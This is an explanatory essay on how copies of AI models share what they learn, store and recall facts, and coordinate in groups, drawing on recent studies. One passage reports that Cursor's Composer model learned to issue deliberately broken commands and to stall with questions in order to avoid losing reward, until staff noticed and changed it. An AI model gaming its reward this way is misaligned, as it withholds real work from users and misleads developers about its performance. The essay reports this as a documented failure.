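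**Merging** averages the weights of separately trained models. It usually works only if the models started from the same trained base, because networks that started from different random weights store the same knowledge in different places. For example, if unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs in one network, but these roles are swapped in the other, averaging gives two units that each respond weakly to both.

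Even copies that start out the same can drift too far apart to average well. In one of Reddy's tests, random errors on the links meant that each site applied a slightly different version of every shared update. The error due to the link was 0.8% after 40 rounds but 28.6% after 640. When the sites were reset to exactly the same weights every ten rounds, it was 0.9%. Copies therefore have to synchronise regularly to keep combining what they learn.

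**Distillation** trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), so the two can have completely different internals. Hinton proposes it as the way for mortal machines to pass on knowledge. The student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers as well as right ones. If the teacher labels a photograph 90% wolf, 9% dog and almost 0% bus, the student learns that wolves look like dogs, which it couldn't learn from the label "wolf" alone. Companies that sell access to a model often provide only its text, so the student has to learn from the answers without their probabilities. As in human teaching, the student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal.

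**Shared notes** need no training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes a method called Agentic Context Engineering, in which software keeps a written playbook, updates it as the model gains experience, and places it at the start of every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI is reportedly building a data platform called Athena on a similar principle, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, where people set shared definitions, agents document rules, and other agents reuse them.

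AI agents can pass on what they learn by writing it down, as organisations have always done with manuals. Agents read quickly, and an operator can show a note to every instance, whereas staff often ignore memos. But the notes agents write are not yet very good. The newsletter The Sequence summarises an evaluation in which agents performed better with skills that AI systems had learned and recorded than with no skills, but worse than with skills written by people.

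**Latent communication** passes one model's internal numerical states, instead of text, to another model. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token at every layer in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared text and cache exchange by giving two models the same multiple-choice questions. In the text version, the first model wrote an analysis for the second to read. In the cache version, a small network converted the first model's cache and blended it into the second's. The cache version was about 3 to 5% more accurate and on average 2.5 times faster. With one pair of very small models, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds, including 1.3 seconds to write the message, while the cache exchange took less than half a second.

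Both models had read the same question, so this shows that two readings of a text combine well, not that one model can pass a discovery to another. A preliminary test by Fu and colleagues comes closer to testing that. A model read worked examples followed by a question, and the researchers then deleted the part of the cache that held the examples. The model scored 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without any examples and 63.4% with the examples still in the cache. Most of the benefit had passed into the model's internal state for the question.

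Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models need a converter. Fu and colleagues compared two models from the same family, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, and found that their caches were very different. They trained a network to translate one model's cache for the other, which brought the caches closer together, but the translated cache covered only part of the range that the receiving model normally uses.

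Caches are also large. If a model stores 2,000 16-bit numbers per token in each of 30 layers, each token takes up 120 kilobytes, compared with about four bytes as text. Sending 30,000 times as many bits improved accuracy by a few per cent, which is another reason not to measure the advantage in bandwidth.

### How much deployed systems learn from use

Most deployed models don't learn from their work. **Continual learning** is the ability to keep learning without losing what one already knows. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored notes, as Transformer explains.

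The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. For example, further training on only a company's tax rules may make a model worse at chemistry. Developers reduce the damage by mixing old data with the new, which makes the training run longer.

Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is to solve. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Baseten (2026), a model-hosting company, argues that no known method escapes the basic trade-off in general-purpose models, and that this pushes companies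 towards narrow specialist ones. In a September interview with Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra still listed continual learning among the problems that might remain unsolved and hold AI back for a decade, though he thought this unlikely.

Google has tried designs in which part of the network keeps learning after release. One of them, Titans, has a small memory module whose weights change when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. In another, Nested Learning, weights change quickly in some layers and slowly in others. Transformer reports that the model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and that the tests measured its memory but not its ability to learn new skills in real settings.

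Cursor is the clearest exception to the practice of keeping a model's weights frozen after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. For Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

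This is close to Bostrom's schedule, but the content is different. Jackson and colleagues say the reward signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress, so the model picks up habits that please many users. If a single instance discovered something on Tuesday morning, that afternoon's version would almost certainly not include it.

### Can copies synchronise every hour?

Today's agents can synchronise their databases, as Bostrom imagined, even when their weights are frozen. But a copy doesn't necessarily know what the others have learned, because it may not have read the entries it can access.

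If a billion copies of an AI system each write one 100-token note an hour, they produce 100 billion tokens an hour. A context window of a million tokens holds 10,000 of those notes, or one in 100,000, so each copy has to search for the notes it needs, and it may not know that a useful one exists. Employees who share a good internal website have much the same problem, though they read more slowly.

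Training the notes into the weights would avoid this, and computing power wouldn't be the obstacle. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so training it on 100 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations. About 13,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could do this in an hour, and anyone who could run a billion copies would have far more chips. Sending out the new weights would take another 40 seconds.

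Making the training work is harder. A model that sees a fact once during training often can't use it afterwards, and each update risks damaging something else. Developers also have to test the new version before a billion copies start using it. Researchers are still working out how to measure success. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a benchmark, ImprintBench, because existing tests didn't show whether a system had absorbed new information or merely memorised it. For example, a system that has absorbed the news that a company has a new chief executive should stop giving the old name, work out who now signs the contracts, and mention the change when it matters, even if nobody asks.

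For now, copies of a model share everything it learned in training. In a few products, they also share new habits every few hours. Otherwise, they share only what someone writes down. Bostrom's picture is therefore reasonably accurate for a training run but not for agents at work.

### What else gets in the way

An AI agent may not be able to learn a job just by studying the detailed logs another agent produces. Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues, note that watching someone else act doesn't always provide the causal information needed to make good decisions. For example, a doctor might learn by phone that a patient has a bacterial infection and prescribe an antibiotic, but the record doesn't include the call. A model trained on many such records learns that patients who get antibiotics usually have bacterial infections. When it later prescribes an antibiotic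 on a guess, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the infection is bacterial, and become more confident without any new evidence.

Records of what an AI copy did should leave out less than records of what a person did. Whatever a copy knew when it acted was in its weights or its context window, and an operator can save both, so a complete log won't be missing something like a phone call that influenced a decision. The log still doesn't show what would have happened if the copy had acted differently, which is why agents usually have to try things for themselves. Jackson and colleagues go to some trouble to train each version of Composer on data that the same version produced, partly because learning from an older version's behaviour is harder.

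Privacy limits what copies of a model can share, and better engineering can't simply remove that limit. Two rival law firms may use copies of the same model, and neither wants the other to benefit from what its own copies have learned. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so contracts with business customers commonly forbid training on their material. Averaging helps a little, because each customer could train on its own premises and send out only weight changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes this as a way to unlock large amounts of privately held data. But weight changes can reveal something about the data behind them, and a firm may object to sharing its methods even if no document leaks. Copies will probably share freely inside one organisation and much less between organisations, roughly as people do. A government or an AI company that runs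 all the copies for its own purposes would not face this barrier.

AI systems that share what they learn can also pass on mistakes, including purely technical ones. When Reddy gave every bit of a 16-bit update a one-in-a-million chance of error, all ten training runs collapsed in the first round, because a single flipped bit can make a number extremely large. Communication networks normally correct such errors.

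AI systems can also pass on bad lessons, which are harder to catch. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer, Cursor's coding model, had learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Unlike one programmer's bad habit, which doesn't pass to colleagues, a habit in a new version of Composer reached all of that version's users at once. Corrections spread equally fast. Cursor's staff noticed while monitoring the model that it was making fewer and fewer edits, changed the reward, and could ship the repaired model to everyone within hours.

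## How much can AI systems store, and how reliably do they recall it?

A lesson that reaches every copy of a model is useful only if a copy can recall it at the right moment. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom wrote that a machine brain could store vastly more than a biological one and retrieve what it stores much faster.

AI systems keep information in three kinds of store, which work so differently that a single figure for a system's "memory" means little.

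| Store | How an item gets in | How the system finds it | How recall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, usually on many texts that repeat the fact | The question starts a calculation that may produce the answer | No answer comes, or a plausible false one does |
| Context window | A person or program inserts the text | The model compares each new token with the earlier ones | The model overlooks the passage or mixes it up with others |
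| Outside database | Software saves an exact copy | A search | The search returns the wrong documents |

### How much fits in the weights

Each fact a language model stores is spread over many weights, and each weight helps store many facts, so researchers have to measure capacity indirectly. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to write a string down in 100 bits, the model must hold the other 604. The researchers added up these savings over all the strings and used larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only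 from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The billion bits that Bostrom cites for an adult brain come to 125 megabytes, which is 3,600 times less.

The 450-gigabyte figure is extrapolated from models with at most 20 million weights, one fifty-thousandth of the size. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment with another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per weight, which would reduce the 450 gigabytes to about 100. But Morris and colleagues call their own figure a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights.

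A bigger problem is that the figures for the model and the brain measure different things. The model's figure is its maximum capacity, measured by filling it with random strings. The billion bits are the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of what a person has retained by adulthood, based largely on experiments on how much people remember of what they read and see. Bostrom himself says it is unclear whether anyone fills their brain in a lifetime, since people take in information so slowly. Comparing hardware instead would reverse the result. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and at 3.6 bits each they would hold a hundred times as much as the trillion-weight model. But nobody knows how many usable bits a synapse stores, so this comparison is no better.

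*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise everything in Wikidata, the public database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. No person could memorise nearly that much. However, a model's weights can hold only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters a token and one bit a character, that text contains about 2,000 times as much information as the weights could hold. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. Genewein and colleagues list memorisation of much of the internet as an advantage of AI systems, which is fair only if it refers to facts repeated on many pages rather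 than the full text of those pages.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model may have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without search tools, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the words it had to supply, or by asking about the fact directly after that passage. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

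The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer at once, they failed to recall 26 to 34%. A fact counts as a failure if the model gets at least one of the four questions wrong more often than not. When the models could reason first, 11 to 12% of all the facts were stored but still couldn't be recalled.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from rarely visited pages as from popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it could directly recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Almost all the models did worse on reversed questions, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue. People often recall the name by thinking of related things, and reasoning seems to help models in a similar way, though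 it takes more time and tokens. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers prioritise it in training. Models have probably stored much less of a small company's records.

### Invented answers

People usually notice when they can't recall a name, but models often give a wrong one instead. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

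Kalai and colleagues attribute models' plausible but false answers to the way developers train and test them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. An invented date also looks just as plausible as a real one. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

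Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the tests on which developers compete discourage it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. On such a test, even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, while an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

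p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then loses one point on average, and an answer with a 95% chance gains half a point.

Scoring may not be the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that large models are fairly good at estimating how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions. If so, better scoring could make use of that ability.

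*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that does penalise guessing. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer doesn't affect it. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

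Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon does this in only 4% of such cases. Outside the Gemini models, the lowest rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can't have room for many facts. Declining to answer when a model doesn't know the answer is evidently a separate skill from knowing many facts.

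The wording of an answer gives readers little help in spotting invented facts. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a confident tone is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Asking another copy of the model doesn't help much either, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Recall from a long text

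Putting the source text into the context window avoids much of this, because the model can work from the text. Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which is about eight novels. A person with eight novels on the desk is a better comparison than human working memory, which Bostrom puts at four or five chunks of information. That person can eventually find any passage, but far more slowly than the model.

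For every new token, the model compares a list of numbers with the lists it has stored for earlier tokens, and draws most on the closest matches. This works very well when the question resembles the relevant passage and little else in the text resembles the question. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that the best models score nearly the maximum on RULER, the standard test of how well models handle long texts.

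Newer tests measure more than whether a model can find a passage. *LEAPS* (2026) tests 30 models on texts from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, measuring whether they can learn a pattern from the text and keep track of something that changes, such as who has a key after hundreds of handovers. Performance on both fell as the texts grew, and models that did equally well on simple recall tests scored differently on these. Many models also did worse than the versions from which developers had trained them, perhaps because the extra training to improve reasoning damages other abilities. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply as the researchers made the tasks harder. A model that can take in a million tokens therefore doesn't necessarily understand all of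 them. Both papers tested models that were current earlier in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and today's models may do better.

AI models can lose accuracy even with fairly short texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares two ordinary language models with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. On one set of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% with texts of around 20,000. The longer texts may have been harder in other ways, but accuracy also fell when the researchers set the length themselves. All three models made least use of evidence near the middle of a text.

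One of those tests, NoLiMa, uses questions that share almost no words with the passage that answers them. For example, a question might ask who has been to Paris when the text says only that Maria lives opposite the Louvre. The model has to connect the Louvre to Paris using what it learned in training, while searching through the rest of the text. Real questions are often like this, because people usually don't know the wording of the passage they need.

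Long contexts are also expensive. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that late tokens can cost up to seven times as much to generate as early ones. It also found that models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when software frequently summarized the older text. People do much the same when they take notes. But whoever writes the summary has to predict what will matter, which is easy when the task is clear from the start. A detail that becomes important only weeks later may have been left out, and is then lost unless someone kept the original text.

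### Searching a database

A database stores exact copies, and its capacity can be increased by adding disks. The main difficulty is finding the right document. Keyword search matches the words in the query, so a search for "glasses" misses a document that only uses the word "spectacles". **Embedding** search is meant to solve this. A neural network turns each document into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the query, and the software returns the documents with the closest lists.

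Geometry limits what this method can find. Suppose each list has only two numbers, scaled so that every document is a point on a circle, and four documents A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order. The query is also a point on the circle, and the two documents nearest to it are always neighbours. So no query will return just A and C. With three numbers per document, the points lie on a sphere and all six pairs become possible, but larger collections have the same problem.

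Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Every set of k documents that a search should be able to return needs its own query point. These points must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a sphere has room for only so many. If the right documents must score at least 2γ higher than all the others, a collection of n documents needs lists of length

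d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 numbers if users may want any pair of documents, and 3,296 if they may want any set of 1,000. The longest lists in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

Nobody will ever ask for most of those sets, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how often real searches fail. Weller and colleagues therefore built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and their tastes and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their first 100 results.

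The proven limit can't be the main reason for these low scores. In a version of the test with just 46 documents, lists of 12 numbers are enough in principle, yet models with lists of up to 4,096 numbers put fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two places. How developers build or train these models must also contribute. Keyword search was almost perfect on the original test, but when the researchers replaced the tastes in the small version with synonyms, its score dropped by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

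Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did far better when it read all 46 documents together with all 1,000 questions, answering every question correctly in one pass. The same approach could work for the full collection. At 150 tokens each, the 50,000 descriptions come to 7.5 million tokens. At the reading speed worked out earlier, eight instances with million-token windows could read them in about 40 seconds, while one person would need nearly ten working weeks. Accuracy falls as the input gets longer, so giving 1,000 instances 50 descriptions each would probably work better. However, combining their results adds errors. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, a model that divided up long documents made mistakes both in classifying the pieces and in merging the answers, and these mistakes compounded as the documents got longer.

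The web is too big to read through for every question, but an agent can search it repeatedly. If "glasses" finds nothing, it can try "spectacles". It can also split a question with five conditions into five searches and compare the results, which gets around the geometric limit because that limit applies to a single query. If each search independently had a 60% chance of finding a document, three searches would find it 94% of the time. Real searches are less independent, because an agent that misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it every time. Still, Claude Opus 5 scores 90.8% on a test of such searching, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Outside tests, an agent also has to decide when to give up on something that may not exist. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search turns up nothing certain.

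### How human groups remember

People also have databases and search engines, so any comparison with a human group has to include these, along with what its members can learn by asking one another. If the two capacity figures are accurate, 3,600 adults whose memories didn't overlap would match the trillion-weight model's capacity. Real memories overlap a great deal, so a real group would have to be larger, but a large university has more than 3,600 staff, as well as a library.

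The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term **transactive memory** for the way groups use what their members know. Each member remembers some things directly and remembers who knows the rest. A doctor on a ward doesn't need to know the dose of a rare drug if she knows which pharmacist does. A group gains knowledge when a member becomes its expert on a subject. Others get that knowledge by asking, and the group loses it when the expert leaves or nobody knows whom to ask. In a 1991 experiment by Wegner and colleagues, dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when the pairs could divide the material as they liked. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers. Such a system takes time to develop, and assignments imposed from outside can easily disrupt it.

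Copies of a model need such a directory only for what each has come across since training. An operator can provide it by making the copies' logs and shared notes searchable. Most human organisations record only a fraction of what their staff know and lose the rest when people resign. A searchable record therefore seems a larger advantage over human groups than the 450 gigabytes, since any firm can buy that much storage.

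A good colleague may also point out that a question is the wrong one, or that the guideline changed last month. Models are much worse at this than at finding information. *Wrong with Confidence* also covers questions that leave out something essential, such as who won the final, without naming the competition. Some responses were requests for clarification, but of the 471 attempted answers, only 27 mentioned the missing detail or stated the assumption behind the answer.

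Bostrom was right about storage. He was also largely right about access when the question is clear and the answer is in writing, because a group of instances can read more text in a minute than the people in an office could in months. The evidence doesn't support the same claim about judging what is relevant. A larger store may even make that harder, because it contains more passages that look like the answer but aren't.

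## Can very large numbers of AI agents coordinate?

A group that knows a lot can still achieve little if its members get in each other's way. Large groups of AI agents can coordinate fairly easily when everyone has to make the same choice and it hardly matters which, as with the side of the road to drive on. More often, a group has to divide a job, do the parts separately and fit the results together. Whether large groups of agents can do this depends on the job and on how it is organised.

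### Agreeing on a convention

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested whether agents can settle on a convention that nobody has chosen for them. Half the agents started with the meaningless label k and half with z. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their labels, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and nobody told them to agree. After each agent had chosen about ten times, the researchers checked whether the group was unanimous.

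The average opinion, m, measures how lopsided a group is. If N₊ of the N agents support the first label and N₋ support the second, then

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N.

So m is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60–40 split, and 1 when everyone supports the first label. For nine of the ten models in the study, the probability that an agent chose the first label was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals its input for small inputs. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and picks at random. In a group split 60–40, an agent with β = 0.5 joins the larger side 55% of the time, and one with β = 2 joins it 69% of the time.

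The agents can reach agreement only if β is greater than 1, because otherwise majorities shrink. If agents with β = 0.5 all choose again, a majority of 60% falls to 55%, then to 52.5%, and the group drifts back to an even split. With β = 2, the same majority grows to 69%, 82% and 93%, and levels off at about 98%. Each time everyone chooses again, an average opinion of m becomes tanh(βm). For small m this is about βm, which is larger than m only if β is above 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms line up only below a certain temperature.

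Unanimity takes more than that. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% for β = 2. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at a time, so before long it will happen to have none. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and they will almost never all conform at once. Roughly, a group becomes unanimous within a reasonable time only if

β > ½ ln N,

which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

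For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which unanimity is practically impossible. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its limit may have been in the thousands. All four models date from 2024.

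De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with a human limit of about 200, a version of Dunbar's number. But the evidence for that number is weak, and they didn't give people the same test. A thousand people who each had to read 999 names before every choice might also do badly, and would probably ask to use a simpler method, such as a show of hands.

A similar remedy works for the models. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the experiment with six models and traced the size limit to the long list of opinions. When the split was 75–25, the models followed the majority however long the list was. But as the list grew, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B became less likely to follow a slight majority. Two newer models that reason before they answer, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed no such decline. When Itkin added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions giving the number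 of supporters of each label, the model's β stopped falling.

GPT-4o can evidently read the list, although Itkin concludes that the limit is one of perception. When Itkin asked it only which label was more common, its answers didn't get worse as the lists got longer. De Marzo and colleagues also found little difference between models, or between short and long lists, on simple counting tasks. It seems that GPT-4o can find the majority when asked, but doesn't reliably work it out before making its own choice. Under either explanation, a program that keeps a tally removes the limit.

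The claim that some models have no limit also depends on what counts as consensus. Itkin counts any lasting majority, which requires only β > 1. One of the six, a DeepSeek model, had a steady β of about 1.9, so its groups can reach a lasting majority at any size. De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity, which these groups would rarely reach beyond about 45 agents, although about 97% of a larger group would support the same label. That much agreement is probably enough for choosing a file format, but it would be disastrous for traffic.

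Most models prefer some labels to others, and strongly prefer "yes" to "no", so De Marzo and colleagues swapped the labels at random in the experiment to cancel the preference. In ordinary use, a shared preference is the easiest way for copies to agree, because they can make the same choice without communicating. An operator can also write the convention into every agent's instructions, which takes far fewer tokens than letting the agents work it out. If each line of the list takes five tokens, 1,000 agents that each choose ten times read about 50 million tokens to settle one two-way choice.

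### Dividing work

Agents that share a job have to make different choices that fit together, and a tally doesn't help with that. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied when a team does better than a single agent. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, either as one agent or as a team organised in one of four ways, and compared 260 combinations.

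| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Average turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; software joins the agents' results together at the end | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other, in rounds of debate | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A lead agent with each of the others | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent with each of the others, and some of the others directly | 44.3 | 45.2% |

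Independent teams needed 58% more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more.

All the systems had about the same total token budget, averaging 4,800 per task, so those that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. A single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, while the hybrid teams had about 110, or 80 words, which left little room to work out a plan and explain it to another agent.

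Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks, but results varied widely between tasks. The last two columns of the next table show the change relative to the single agent's score. For example, +81% means that the best teams solved 63.1% of the financial tasks, while the single agent solved 34.9%.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
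|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily. When several agents assess a merger, one can read the company's official filings while a second follows the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. They don't need each other's results, and the lead agent combines their work at the end. A single agent has to do all this in sequence, and in the logs it ran out of turns before it had looked at much.

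Using multiple agents hurt performance most in Minecraft planning, because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. This resembles Brooks's law, since the job couldn't be divided and the extra agents mainly produced messages.

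Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of coordinating stays the same. In the two sets of software tasks, this rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and task. But on the office tasks, decentralised teams still improved slightly on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The full 20-parameter statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, and the 45% threshold is based on only six kinds of task.

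The lead agent in a centralised team adds a lot of overhead, but it can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. In the independent teams, no agent checked the work. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that failures cause, based on the agents' logs. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% with a single agent to 63% with an independent team.

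The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A formula fitted to the averages is

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. Doubling a team roughly triples the number of turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. Most of the data come from teams of no more than four, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams that used Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams that used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

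### How large should a team be?

Two later studies look more closely at team size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, put one to eight copies of a model into a group chat. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything that came before, and the first speaker then wrote the answer. The total amount of text the agents read grows roughly with the square of their number. With 200-token contributions, two agents read about 3,000 tokens in total, while eight read about 55,000, or 18 times as many.

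Small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, got worse as the group grew. Models with 70 or 72 billion weights often improved with the first few agents and then declined. The drop was largest in reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin a proof and later agents build on the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B's score on logical reasoning fell 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Factual questions were less affected, since agents that remember the answer can outvote one that doesn't.

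Li and colleagues describe AI agents discussing Aristotle's idea of knowing what is right and doing wrong anyway. Groups of two or three agents stayed on the subject. Groups of four or five spent much of the discussion apologising to and praising one another, and some agents confused the idea with a different Greek concept. In a group of eight, so many agents repeated the right answer that the confusion no longer mattered.

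Longer conversations might reduce accuracy because models handle long texts less well. To test this, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with filler. Qwen2.5 72B still did best in abstract algebra with a medium-sized group, scoring 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the differences between 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51 could easily be chance. A different system with no fixed speaking order also peaked at four or five agents in algebra, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable. The quadratic growth in reading doesn't depend on the sample.

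In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the same instructions and model throughout. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose.

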